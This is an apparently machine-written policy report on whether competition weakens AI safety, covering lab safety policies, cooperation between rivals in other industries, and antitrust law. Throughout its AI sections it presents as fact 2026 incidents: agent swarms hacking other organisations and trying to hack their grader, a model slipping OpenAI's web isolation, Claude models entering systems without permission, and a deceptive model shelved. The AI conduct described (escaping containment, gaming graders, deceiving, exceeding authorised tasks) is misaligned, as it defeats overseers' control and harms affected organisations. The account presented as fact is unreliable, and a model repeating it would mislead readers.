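| | Universities and companies | Structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | About 2.5 months shorter | Nearly 2 months longer |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower |

Even if the genomics groups' whole decline in quality comes from harder proteins, that leaves about 60% of the decline at universities and companies (0.39 standard deviations) for competition to explain. Hill and Stein think this is probably an underestimate, because the genomics groups may also care somewhat about being first.

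The genomics groups also finished more than a year sooner on average, mainly because they seldom wrote papers, and their structures were no worse, so a short project is not necessarily rushed. To test whether competition itself changes behaviour, Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who believed competition was fierce worked faster and ran fewer quality checks.

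Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repair work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, and that it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. AI developers can also repair many faults after release, but they may not get the chance if a fault lets a model escape their control.

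### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some AI companies' safety policies allow for weaker safeguards if a rival goes ahead, which shows how those companies expect to respond to competition. It is harder to tell whether competition has already made developers cut corners, because there is no archive of scores for how carefully each company tested each model, and every frontier developer has rivals, so none can serve as a comparison.

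The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with highly dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision, on the grounds that if a rival had already created the danger, Anthropic would add little to it.

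That argument can be right in a single case. If anyone can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan a cyberattack, strong safeguards on a second model stop fewer attacks. But the clause also ties each company's standard to the least careful developer at the frontier. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that rate 4. OpenAI could then lower its safeguards to 5 and still be the more careful of the two. A developer that knows this can get its rivals to lower their standards by lowering its own.

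Anthropic's February 2026 revision went further. The company had promised, apart from that exception, to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The new version dropped that promise and separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors were racing ahead.

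Kaplan's explanation is some of the most direct evidence that rivalry weakened a safety commitment, since he helped make the decision and gave competition as the reason. His explanation doesn't show that any particular model received less testing. OpenAI's clause is weaker evidence, because a company can write an exception and never use it.

### Shorter tests

In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI had unveiled the model that May, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing suggests OpenAI had Google in mind, but companies set launch dates for many reasons. OpenAI denied cutting corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

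The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, when it had once given them months. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release models quickly and keep ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Both explanations could be true. The genomics groups show that a shorter process can be just as good if people drop only the parts that don't affect quality. To tell efficiency from haste, an outsider would need to know which tests OpenAI dropped and whether those tests would have caught faults that people later found in the released models, but nobody has published that comparison.

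More recently, according to Basu, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company several months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. If so, pressure from rivals is a plausible reason, but the executives may also have thought the warnings were wrong.

Incidents in which AI models hacked other organisations are poor evidence of whether competition has made developers cut corners. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and that Meta has disclosed a similar incident. The companies are competing, so haste could explain the shared problem. But they also build similar models and test them in similar ways, which could produce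 the same failures even without haste.

### What staff say about slowing down alone

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The statement describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of progress.

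*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386 signatures by 19 September. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that nobody was willing to stop alone.

The people who made this statement know their companies' deadlines, and they work for competitors, so they have little reason to coordinate a convenient story. Their statement is therefore good evidence that competition discourages slowing down. But they didn't describe any test that their employers skipped or shortened. Some of them also help set their own company's pace, and it is more comfortable to attribute that pace to outside pressure than to their own choices.

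The statement may also have made cooperation a little easier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it partly because it would create common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate. In the models where developers would be careful if they trusted their rivals to be careful, learning that many people at rival companies want to slow down can lead a developer to be careful too.

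### From a call to slow down to the White House accord

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the first of his two essays on pace, in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since roughly that summer. The second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

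Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step on its own, but it did not make a similar unilateral promise to limit its rate of progress. Amodei argued that a coordinated approach would gain time without giving up commercial advantage. Anthropic's choice fits the theory that competition is the obstacle, since giving evaluators access reduces a company's lead much less than slowing down does.

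Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk soon endorsed the general idea. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that it would protect the companies already in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead at the time and preparing to go public. A leader has more to gain than its rivals from keeping the current ranking. This doesn't explain why the others endorsed the idea, though doing so committed them to nothing.

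Seventeen days after the essay, on 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House accord. Mascellino describes its four layers of controls:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and tries to ensure that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
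3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. A committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may make its models more capable. The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which leaves each of them to choose its own pace. The accord is also voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, while Amodei told reporters that it was only a start.

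Competition is only one possible reason for leaving out a speed limit. Basu reports that Trump treats American dominance in AI as part of his legacy, and Trump had promised that day not to stifle the technology. Competition law also makes an agreement on speed riskier for companies than an agreement on audits.

The controls could still make it harder to cut corners, because an auditor might notice a missing test. Their effect depends on what companies were already doing. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that existing guardrails sometimes failed. For example, the model behind the Hugging Face breach got around OpenAI's mechanism for isolating it from the web.

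Amodei sees the accord's call for outside evaluators as similar to the step Anthropic had already taken. This may be what he calls a race to the top, in which one company's good practice pushes others to match it. But the accord also followed a series of public failures at several companies, which gave all of them a reason to accept more outside checks. Amodei admits that his strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

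### Two models held back

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

This shows that a safety test can stop a release even when rivals are close behind. But OpenAI may also have had good commercial reasons to wait, since customers don't want an assistant that deceives them or does things they haven't authorised, and another incident would have hurt the company's reputation. A harder case for a developer would be a model that customers would like and that worries only the safety team.

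Anthropic's delay is closer to that test, since it affected a model that didn't exist yet. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, which a thief could use to run the model. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to safety-related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

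*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic therefore gave up part of its lead without any promise that other developers would wait.

Anthropic could afford the delay better than most developers. It had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares began trading 11 days before it announced the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's share price is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that investors always punish caution. They might respond differently to a company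 that is behind or still looking for money.

The delay will probably do little to slow AI as a whole. In a response written by Lifland, the AI Futures Project estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay and its competitors have not stopped. This fits the claim that one company can't slow the frontier much alone, but the delay still gives Anthropic six weeks to make its own next model safer.

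Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before they use it for their own AI research. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect using the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Both delays are longer than the waits, presumably because the wait applies again to each new model. But researchers could keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly weaker, so even the 60-day wait would provide only about a third of the extra year that Amodei had hoped for.

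## What happened when rivals in other industries cooperated on safety and research?

In the best-known cases, cooperation between rivals worked well when they shared information about dangers and each company stayed free to do better than the rest. It slowed progress on safety when they agreed to hold back. Whether an accident would hurt the companies themselves also mattered, perhaps more than the terms of their agreement.

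### The American smog agreement

In the early 1950s, researchers found that cars were a major cause of smog. American carmakers responded with a joint research programme, which the federal government encouraged. Judge Manuel Real described its terms in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973). Under an agreement dated 1 July 1955, the companies shared their patents and technical data on pollution controls. They also agreed not to publish results or offer a device to the public unless all of them consented.

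The consent rule let each carmaker stop the others from introducing a device until it agreed. A company that didn't have a device ready had good reason to make a rival wait, because a device on one company's cars would show regulators that every company could fit one.

In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association for conspiring to delay pollution controls. Time's *Autos* reported that the suit focused on a device that sends unburned petrol vapour back into the engine. General Motors had developed the device, which cost the buyer only $5 to $10. All cars had it from the 1963 models on, but the government alleged that the companies could have fitted it a year earlier and had agreed to wait. In their own suits, states and cities alleged longer delays. They contended that a more complete version, which became standard nationwide only in 1968, was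 possible for 1961 models.

The government also accused the carmakers of lying when they said they couldn't fit exhaust controls to their 1966 models. Four independent manufacturers outside the agreement had shown that it was possible. They had spent about $20 million on such controls and won California's approval for them, according to an earlier report in Time. The carmakers then met the 1966 date with systems of their own.

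No court decided how much the carmakers' agreement delayed pollution controls. The federal court in Los Angeles noted in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) that a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone. The companies denied wrongdoing and settled in October 1969 without admitting liability. Judge Manuel Real dismissed the states' claims in 1973 because he thought antitrust law was the wrong remedy for dirty air. By then, the states' lawyers said the carmakers were "competing like crazy".

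The settlement barred the companies from conspiring to delay devices and from sharing confidential information about emission controls, according to a summary of *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (Curtis, 1981). The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) explicitly allowed lawful joint research but still banned agreements to delay installation. If the companies agreed to restrict publicity about their research, they had to send the Justice Department a copy of the agreement.

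### German carmakers and the size of a tank

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air. Many diesel cars remove them by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, so the driver must refill more often or the car needs a bigger tank, which leaves less room for luggage.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks from June 2009 to October 2014. They also agreed how far a car should travel between refills and exchanged estimates of how much AdBlue it would use, according to a letter in the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021). The Commission found that the companies had the technology to clean emissions better than the law required but avoided competing to do so. EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021) reports that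 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel.

BMW accepted the fine but disputes that the talks had any effect. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, a BMW press release, Michael Rebstock writes that the company's tanks were much larger than the agreed sizes. He also points out that the Commission dropped its most serious charges, including one about software that limited the dose of AdBlue.

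Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, estimate that the net cost to society was between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion, after subtracting what carmakers and buyers gained from smaller tanks. The average tank in their data held 16 litres, 13 fewer than a car needed to meet the legal limit on the road. They estimate that each extra litre would have cost €42, so a big enough tank would have added about €550 to the cost of making a car.

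They go further than the Commission, whose decision concerned cleaning beyond the legal minimum. In one of their estimates, the industry would have obeyed the law without the agreement. In another, it would have broken the law anyway, but by less. They give three reasons why companies might prefer to break a rule together:

- Each may receive a lighter penalty if regulators catch several companies at once.
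- A company that is also breaking the rule is less likely to report its rivals.
- A small tank looks suspicious only if other cars have bigger ones.

The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' other joint work. They developed a shared software platform for dosing AdBlue, which each company still had to set up for its own cars. They standardised the tank opening so that drivers could use any pump, and they wrote minimum quality requirements for parts, which each company could exceed. Each company could still build a cleaner car under all of these arrangements.

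### A safety code without penalties

The main American chemical trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 to improve the industry's poor public image (Lenox 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Members promised to follow common codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention, and they were free to do more than the codes required.

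King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that plants reported to the government. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members.

This probably happened because the companies shared a reputation. If Responsible Care made the public trust chemical companies more, a member that had changed nothing would benefit too, and the programme had no explicit penalties for such members. It may also have attracted companies with poor records, since they had the most to gain from appearing responsible.

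We can't conclude from this comparison that the programme was useless. Non-members may have improved partly because Responsible Care raised expectations for the whole industry, and reported emissions are a poor measure of the risk of a rare disaster. But the comparison is a reason to be cautious about judging AI companies by the codes they sign.

### Sharing research on computer chips

In 1987, 14 American chipmakers that were losing ground to foreign competitors formed a research consortium called SEMATECH, with $100 million a year from the government. In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) used company accounts to test two ideas about its effect on members' research. Members' total research spending should have risen if SEMATECH committed them to research that each would have been reluctant to fund alone, and fallen if it mainly saved them from repeating each other's work.

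Irwin and Klenow estimated that SEMATECH's members cut their R&D spending by about $300 million a year. Replacing their own money with the government's would account for at most $100 million of that, so they seem to have also saved by duplicating less research. However, *SEMATECH Revisited* describes the estimated effect as small and only marginally significant.

The drop in research spending by SEMATECH's members was good if they stopped repeating each other's experiments, but bad if they stopped trying different ones. Company accounts don't show which happened, and economic theory allows for both. For AI developers, SEMATECH is therefore better evidence that joint research saves money than that it finds better methods.

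### Nuclear operators inspect each other

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident. They accepted its standards because they recognised that one company's mistake affected them all, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, Joseph Rees describes its success as surprising.

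If a reactor accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law requires every reactor owner to contribute. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how well the others train their staff. In the chemical industry, by contrast, members mainly shared a reputation.

INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) identifies two institutions that strengthen it. The industry's mutual insurer uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums, so a bad result can cost an operator money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke a plant's licence if pressure from other operators fails. Some researchers think the industry regulates itself well only because the government might otherwise impose stricter rules.

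It is hard to tell how much of the improvement in nuclear safety is due to INPO. Every American operator belongs to it, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the government also changed its own regulation after the accident. The paper on insurance calls nuclear power an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but the government was regulating the industry throughout.

When INPO began, most operators were utilities whose prices the government set, and they rarely competed for customers, so they lost little by helping each other. Around half of the country's reactors later passed to companies that sold electricity at market prices, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors before and after the change with reactors that did not change hands, and found that safety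 improved. Incidents are expensive for such companies because a reactor that is shut down earns nothing. Competition therefore doesn't have to make companies careless if carelessness quickly costs them money.

### Airlines pool their data

Airlines compete much harder than those utilities did, yet they share detailed safety data through two partnerships with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, founded in 1997, develops safety measures. A newer programme called ASIAS collects data from many airlines to find dangers before they cause accidents.

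Pooling helps because the warning signs are rare. Suppose a cockpit alarm confuses pilots once in 100,000 flights. An airline with 100,000 flights a year would see about one case and might blame the pilot. Ten such airlines would together see about ten cases, enough to suggest a problem with the alarm.

Several rules make it safer for an airline to share its data. MITRE, which is not an airline, analyses the data. Since 2010, an airline has been able to compare itself with an anonymous average without seeing any one rival's record, according to ASIAS's *About*. The airlines also limit how others may use their data. Rosenkrans (2011) reports in *No Turning Back* that these limits had not hampered the analysts as some people had feared. Airlines adopt the resulting safety measures voluntarily, but government inspectors follow up on how they deal with the risks.

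The risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. MITRE credits the safety team with the whole reduction, while the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* also credits new aircraft and regulations. ASIAS can't explain much of the drop, because the programme began only around 2007. The safety team mostly studied past accidents in its first decade. In 2014 the team adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without waiting for an accident, which is better evidence for pooling data.

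Collecting data is not enough, though. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters near the airport but neither analysed them properly nor acted in time. Investigators said the FAA had mostly reviewed thousands of such encounters one at a time, looking for broken rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. They also said managers often discouraged staff from filing reports because the reports made the facility look bad.

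### What made the difference

| Case | What companies coordinated | Could one company do better than the rest? | Who could check or apply pressure? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American smog controls | Shared data and a veto over releases | Only if the others agreed | Outside manufacturers showed what was possible | Alleged delays of a year or more |
| German exhaust cleaning | Tank sizes and refill distances | Yes, but the agreement discouraged it | Regulators, who had trouble judging real emissions | Probably more pollution |
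| Responsible Care | Common codes of practice | Yes | The association, without explicit penalties | Slower improvement than non-members |
| SEMATECH | Joint research | Yes | The government helped pay | Probably less duplication |
| Nuclear peer review | Inspections and standards | Yes | A regulator and an insurer | Safer plants, with several causes |
| Airline data | Pooled safety data | Yes | A separate analyst and a regulator | Fewer deaths, with several causes |

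Companies shared information in both the good and the bad cases, so what they shared matters. An airline that reports a confusing alarm helps others avoid a danger, while a carmaker that reveals the size of its next tank tells its rivals how little they can do without falling behind. For an AI developer, warning others about a new way around a model's safeguards is like reporting the alarm, and telling competitors how many weeks of testing it plans before its next release is like revealing the tank size.

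Leaving each company free to do better prevents the worst agreements, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to improve. Members of Responsible Care had that freedom, while nuclear operators and airlines also had regulators watching them and a lot to lose from an accident.

These six cases can't show how much of the difference came from the agreements. A plane crash hurts the airline, while most of the harm from car exhaust falls on people who had no part in the sale. If the carmakers had only pooled data, as airlines do, they might still have been slow to use it. The sample is also uneven because it leaves out undiscovered cartels and modest programmes that quietly achieved nothing.

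### How AI development differs

Like airlines, AI developers lose business when customers notice faults, and a serious incident can bring stricter rules for all of them. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face's systems helped persuade rivals to discuss common limits, a little as Three Mile Island did in the nuclear industry. But a developer can also profit from a model whose dangers fall mostly on the public, as carmakers profited from dirty engines.

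No American regulator has the power over AI models that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over reactors. Auditors under the White House accord can report a problem but can't revoke a licence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how some researchers want to borrow a stronger rule from nuclear regulation, which would require developers to show that certain risks are below a set limit. Showing this is harder for AI than for reactors, since test results may not carry over to more capable models.

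The airline model is easier to copy. Developers already limit how they use information shared through the Frontier Model Forum. They could also give their incident reports to a separate analyst, who might notice that several companies' models had escaped test environments in the same way. The Washington collision suggests that the analyst would need authority to demand a response, and that staff would need protection when they report embarrassing failures.

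The carmakers in the smog agreement allegedly held back a remedy, whereas AI developers who agreed to slow down would be holding back the product that creates the danger. But a badly written agreement could hold back remedies too. If companies promised not to train any new model for a year, they might delay one that was easier to monitor. And if they treated the accord's four layers of controls as the most that anyone should do, they would repeat the German carmakers' mistake. Competition law has its own tests for distinguishing such agreements.

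The carmakers in the smog programme had to find new methods, whereas the nuclear operators mostly had to spread known good practice. Even within the programme, Chrysler kept arguing for changes to the engine while others favoured add-on devices. But outside manufacturers, rather than the carmakers, showed that exhaust controls were ready. They could test their devices on any car they bought, but outside safety researchers can't test a method on an unreleased AI model unless its developer gives them access.

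## Does competition law allow safety agreements between AI developers?

Competition law generally allows AI developers to share safety results, test each other's models and write common standards, as long as they don't use these arrangements to avoid competing. A private agreement to slow down development is much riskier legally, because American courts might rule it illegal without considering whether it improved safety.

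### What American law prohibits

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act (1890) bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They also require an agreement between at least two parties, so a developer that decides by itself to slow down doesn't break Section 1, even if its customers get worse products.

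Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, which compares an agreement's harm to competition with its benefits to competition. They usually take three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality.
2. The companies show that it also benefits competition, for example by making possible a product that none of them could make alone.
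3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

Other agreements are per se illegal, meaning courts condemn them without this comparison. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives price fixing and dividing up markets as examples. Agreements to limit output are usually per se illegal too. Customers who win an antitrust suit can collect three times their losses, so if an illegal agreement cost subscribers $100 million, the developers could owe them $300 million.

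The Supreme Court has sometimes been more flexible about limits on output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), it reviewed a plan that limited how many college football games could be televised. The Court applied the rule of reason because sports teams have to agree on some things to have a competition at all, but it still struck the plan down. AI developers would find it harder to get their agreements judged under the rule of reason on that basis, since each can build a model without the others' consent.

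### Why safety may not be a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to bid against each other on price. A client had to choose an engineer first and negotiate the fee afterwards. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies the decision to AI.

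The Court held that judges applying the rule of reason may ask only whether an agreement helps or harms competition, because Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public. It did not find that the engineers were wrong about safety, but under its ruling an industry that considers itself an exception has to persuade Congress, not the courts.

AI developers who agreed to slow down would make much the same argument as the engineers, that competition leads them to sell dangerous work. Economists' models of technology races support this argument, but a court that followed the 1978 decision would not consider those models.

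Safety can still help a developer's case if it makes a product better for the people who buy it. If two companies share a test that catches coding models deleting files, their customers get better products and the companies can keep competing. A developer would find it harder to argue that reducing the risk to people who never buy AI benefits competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state governments that needn't follow federal policy.

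### The law on joint research

Congress has reduced the legal risk for rivals that do research together. It passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, after supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits was slowing American technology, and later extended it to joint production and standards bodies. Under the law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. Experiments, prototype tests and exchanges of research findings can all qualify, so Felstead thinks a well-drafted safety project could too.

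Companies get more protection if they notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing a written agreement. Notification doesn't make the venture legal, but someone who sues successfully can recover only their actual losses, which in the example above would be $100 million instead of $300 million.

The act doesn't cover exchanges of price or sales information that the research doesn't need, or agreements to restrict output. It also doesn't cover most promises not to do other research, unless the companies need them to protect confidential information. This last exclusion favours diversity of approaches, because two developers can study one safety method together but the act won't protect a promise to abandon their work on another.

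Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the act rarely suits urgent safety work. A researcher who discovers a dangerous weakness may want to call someone at another company the same day, when there is no formal contract to notify anyone about.

### European law

Developers that sell in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101(1) bans agreements that have the aim or effect of restricting competition and may affect trade between member states. It lists limits on technical development as an example, which allowed the European Commission to fine German carmakers for coordinating on exhaust cleaning.

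Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- It restricts the companies no more than the benefit requires.
- It doesn't let them eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The companies have to prove that their agreement meets all four conditions. Any agreement can qualify in principle, so European law has no exact equivalent of per se illegality. But open limits on output rarely qualify. A slowdown that included every leading developer would have particular trouble with the last condition, because customers would have no leading developer outside the agreement to switch to.

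The EU treats joint research more generously. Agreements between competitors are automatically exempt if the companies' combined market share is no more than 25% and the agreements avoid certain serious restrictions, though the Commission can withdraw the exemption if an agreement harms competition in research too much. Some pairs of frontier developers could exceed the limit, depending on how the Commission defined the market. They would then have to assess their agreement against the four conditions. European guidance that Felstead quotes favours partners who contribute complementary skills. By that standard, a project that combined one company's interpretability research with another's work on monitoring would be easier to justify than one that merged two similar teams.

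### How the law applies to each form of coordination

The table applies the American rules to the five forms of coordination. Its judgements are inferences, because courts have rarely had to apply these rules to AI safety.

| Form of coordination | Likely legal test | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing results | Rule of reason, if there is an agreement at all | Including prices, product plans or release dates |
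| Testing each other's models | Rule of reason | Access to unreleased models |
| Dividing research topics | Rule of reason if it is part of real joint research | Promising to stay out of a rival's topic |
| Common standards | Usually rule of reason | Excluding a rival's method, or forbidding members to do better |
| Agreeing on pace | Possibly per se illegal | Binding limits and penalties for breaking them |

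Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements, so it rarely covers publishing a paper, which a developer usually decides to do alone. Private exchanges between developers involve an agreement, but warnings about a shared danger rarely reduce competition. The legal risk rises when a warning also reveals what a company will sell next. A company reporting a new jailbreak can describe the attack without naming the model it is about to release.

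Testing a rival's public model reveals little that a paying customer couldn't learn. Testing unreleased models would be more useful because the developer could fix problems before release, but it would also show the rival what was coming. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only public models in 2025 because they feared regulators, though they would also have had commercial reasons to protect unreleased ones. An outside evaluator could run the same tests on both companies' models and give each company only its own results.

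Dividing research topics could look like dividing a market, which is per se illegal. It is legally safer for each company to say which topic it will take on, and for both to share their findings and remain free to work on anything. This is also better for finding safe methods, since a second team can step in if the first gets stuck.

Standards can improve products, but companies can also use them to keep out a rival's technology. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring paid for more than 200 people to join a standards association and vote against approving plastic pipe, which they argued was a fire danger. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a maker of plastic pipe could sue over the vote. An AI safety standard that named one training technique could similarly shut out a company with a better one, and that company could challenge the standard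 under antitrust law.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may get limited help from the NCRPA for their planned standards body. The act protects qualifying standards organisations from triple damages, but not the companies that take part in them. To qualify, an organisation must be open and balance different interests, which would be difficult if three competitors controlled it.

The White House accord has a different legal weakness. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments, so the companies that signed can't say that the law forced them to act together. The President's support doesn't give them immunity either; the federal government encouraged the carmakers' joint smog research before suing them over it. The accord's terms reduce the risk because they don't limit what anyone can sell.

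### Why agreeing on pace is the hardest case

Researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met an agreed safety threshold. Felstead compares several versions of the scheme:

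- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under pressure from the public. This carries little risk, because there is no agreement.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's product.
- The developers sign a binding agreement with each other. A court could treat this as a plain limit on output and condemn it per se.

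AI developers are more likely to pause if they have promised to, can check on each other and face penalties for cheating. These features would also help prove a competition case against the pause, because each is evidence of an agreement and the penalties show that the companies meant to limit one another.

The closest American precedent for an agreement to slow a technology is the smog case, in which carmakers were accused of conspiring to delay pollution controls. They settled before a court could rule on whether they had broken antitrust law. AI developers would be delaying a technology because it is dangerous, but that may make no legal difference. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that public safety justified restricting competition.

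A single joint project could raise the same problem. For example, OpenAI promises in its Charter to help a careful rival finish first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but Felstead points out that the rival would presumably have to agree to the help. The two companies would then have an agreement under which one withdrew its product. A full merger would avoid some questions under Section 1 but would face a separate review of whether it reduced competition too much.

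### The missing guidelines

Until December 2024, companies could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC had published in 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies would analyse joint projects and described "safety zones", types of collaboration that the agencies would not normally challenge. One zone covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could produce a close substitute.

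The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had changed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. The withdrawal itself did not change the law, so a joint project that was legal in November 2024 was still legal in January 2025. But lawyers no longer had an official document to cite.

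In 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on what should replace the guidelines. Organisations as politically different as the research institute RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which usually opposes regulation, asked them to address AI safety. The agencies were still working on the replacement in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what it should cover. In November, experts on the Chamber's panel were still calling for guidance on AI safety agreements.

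Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review of a specific plan, or the FTC for an advisory opinion on it. According to Just Security, the answer often takes months. That may be acceptable for a standards body that will operate for years, but it is too slow for a newly discovered weakness.

### The waiver request and the lawsuit

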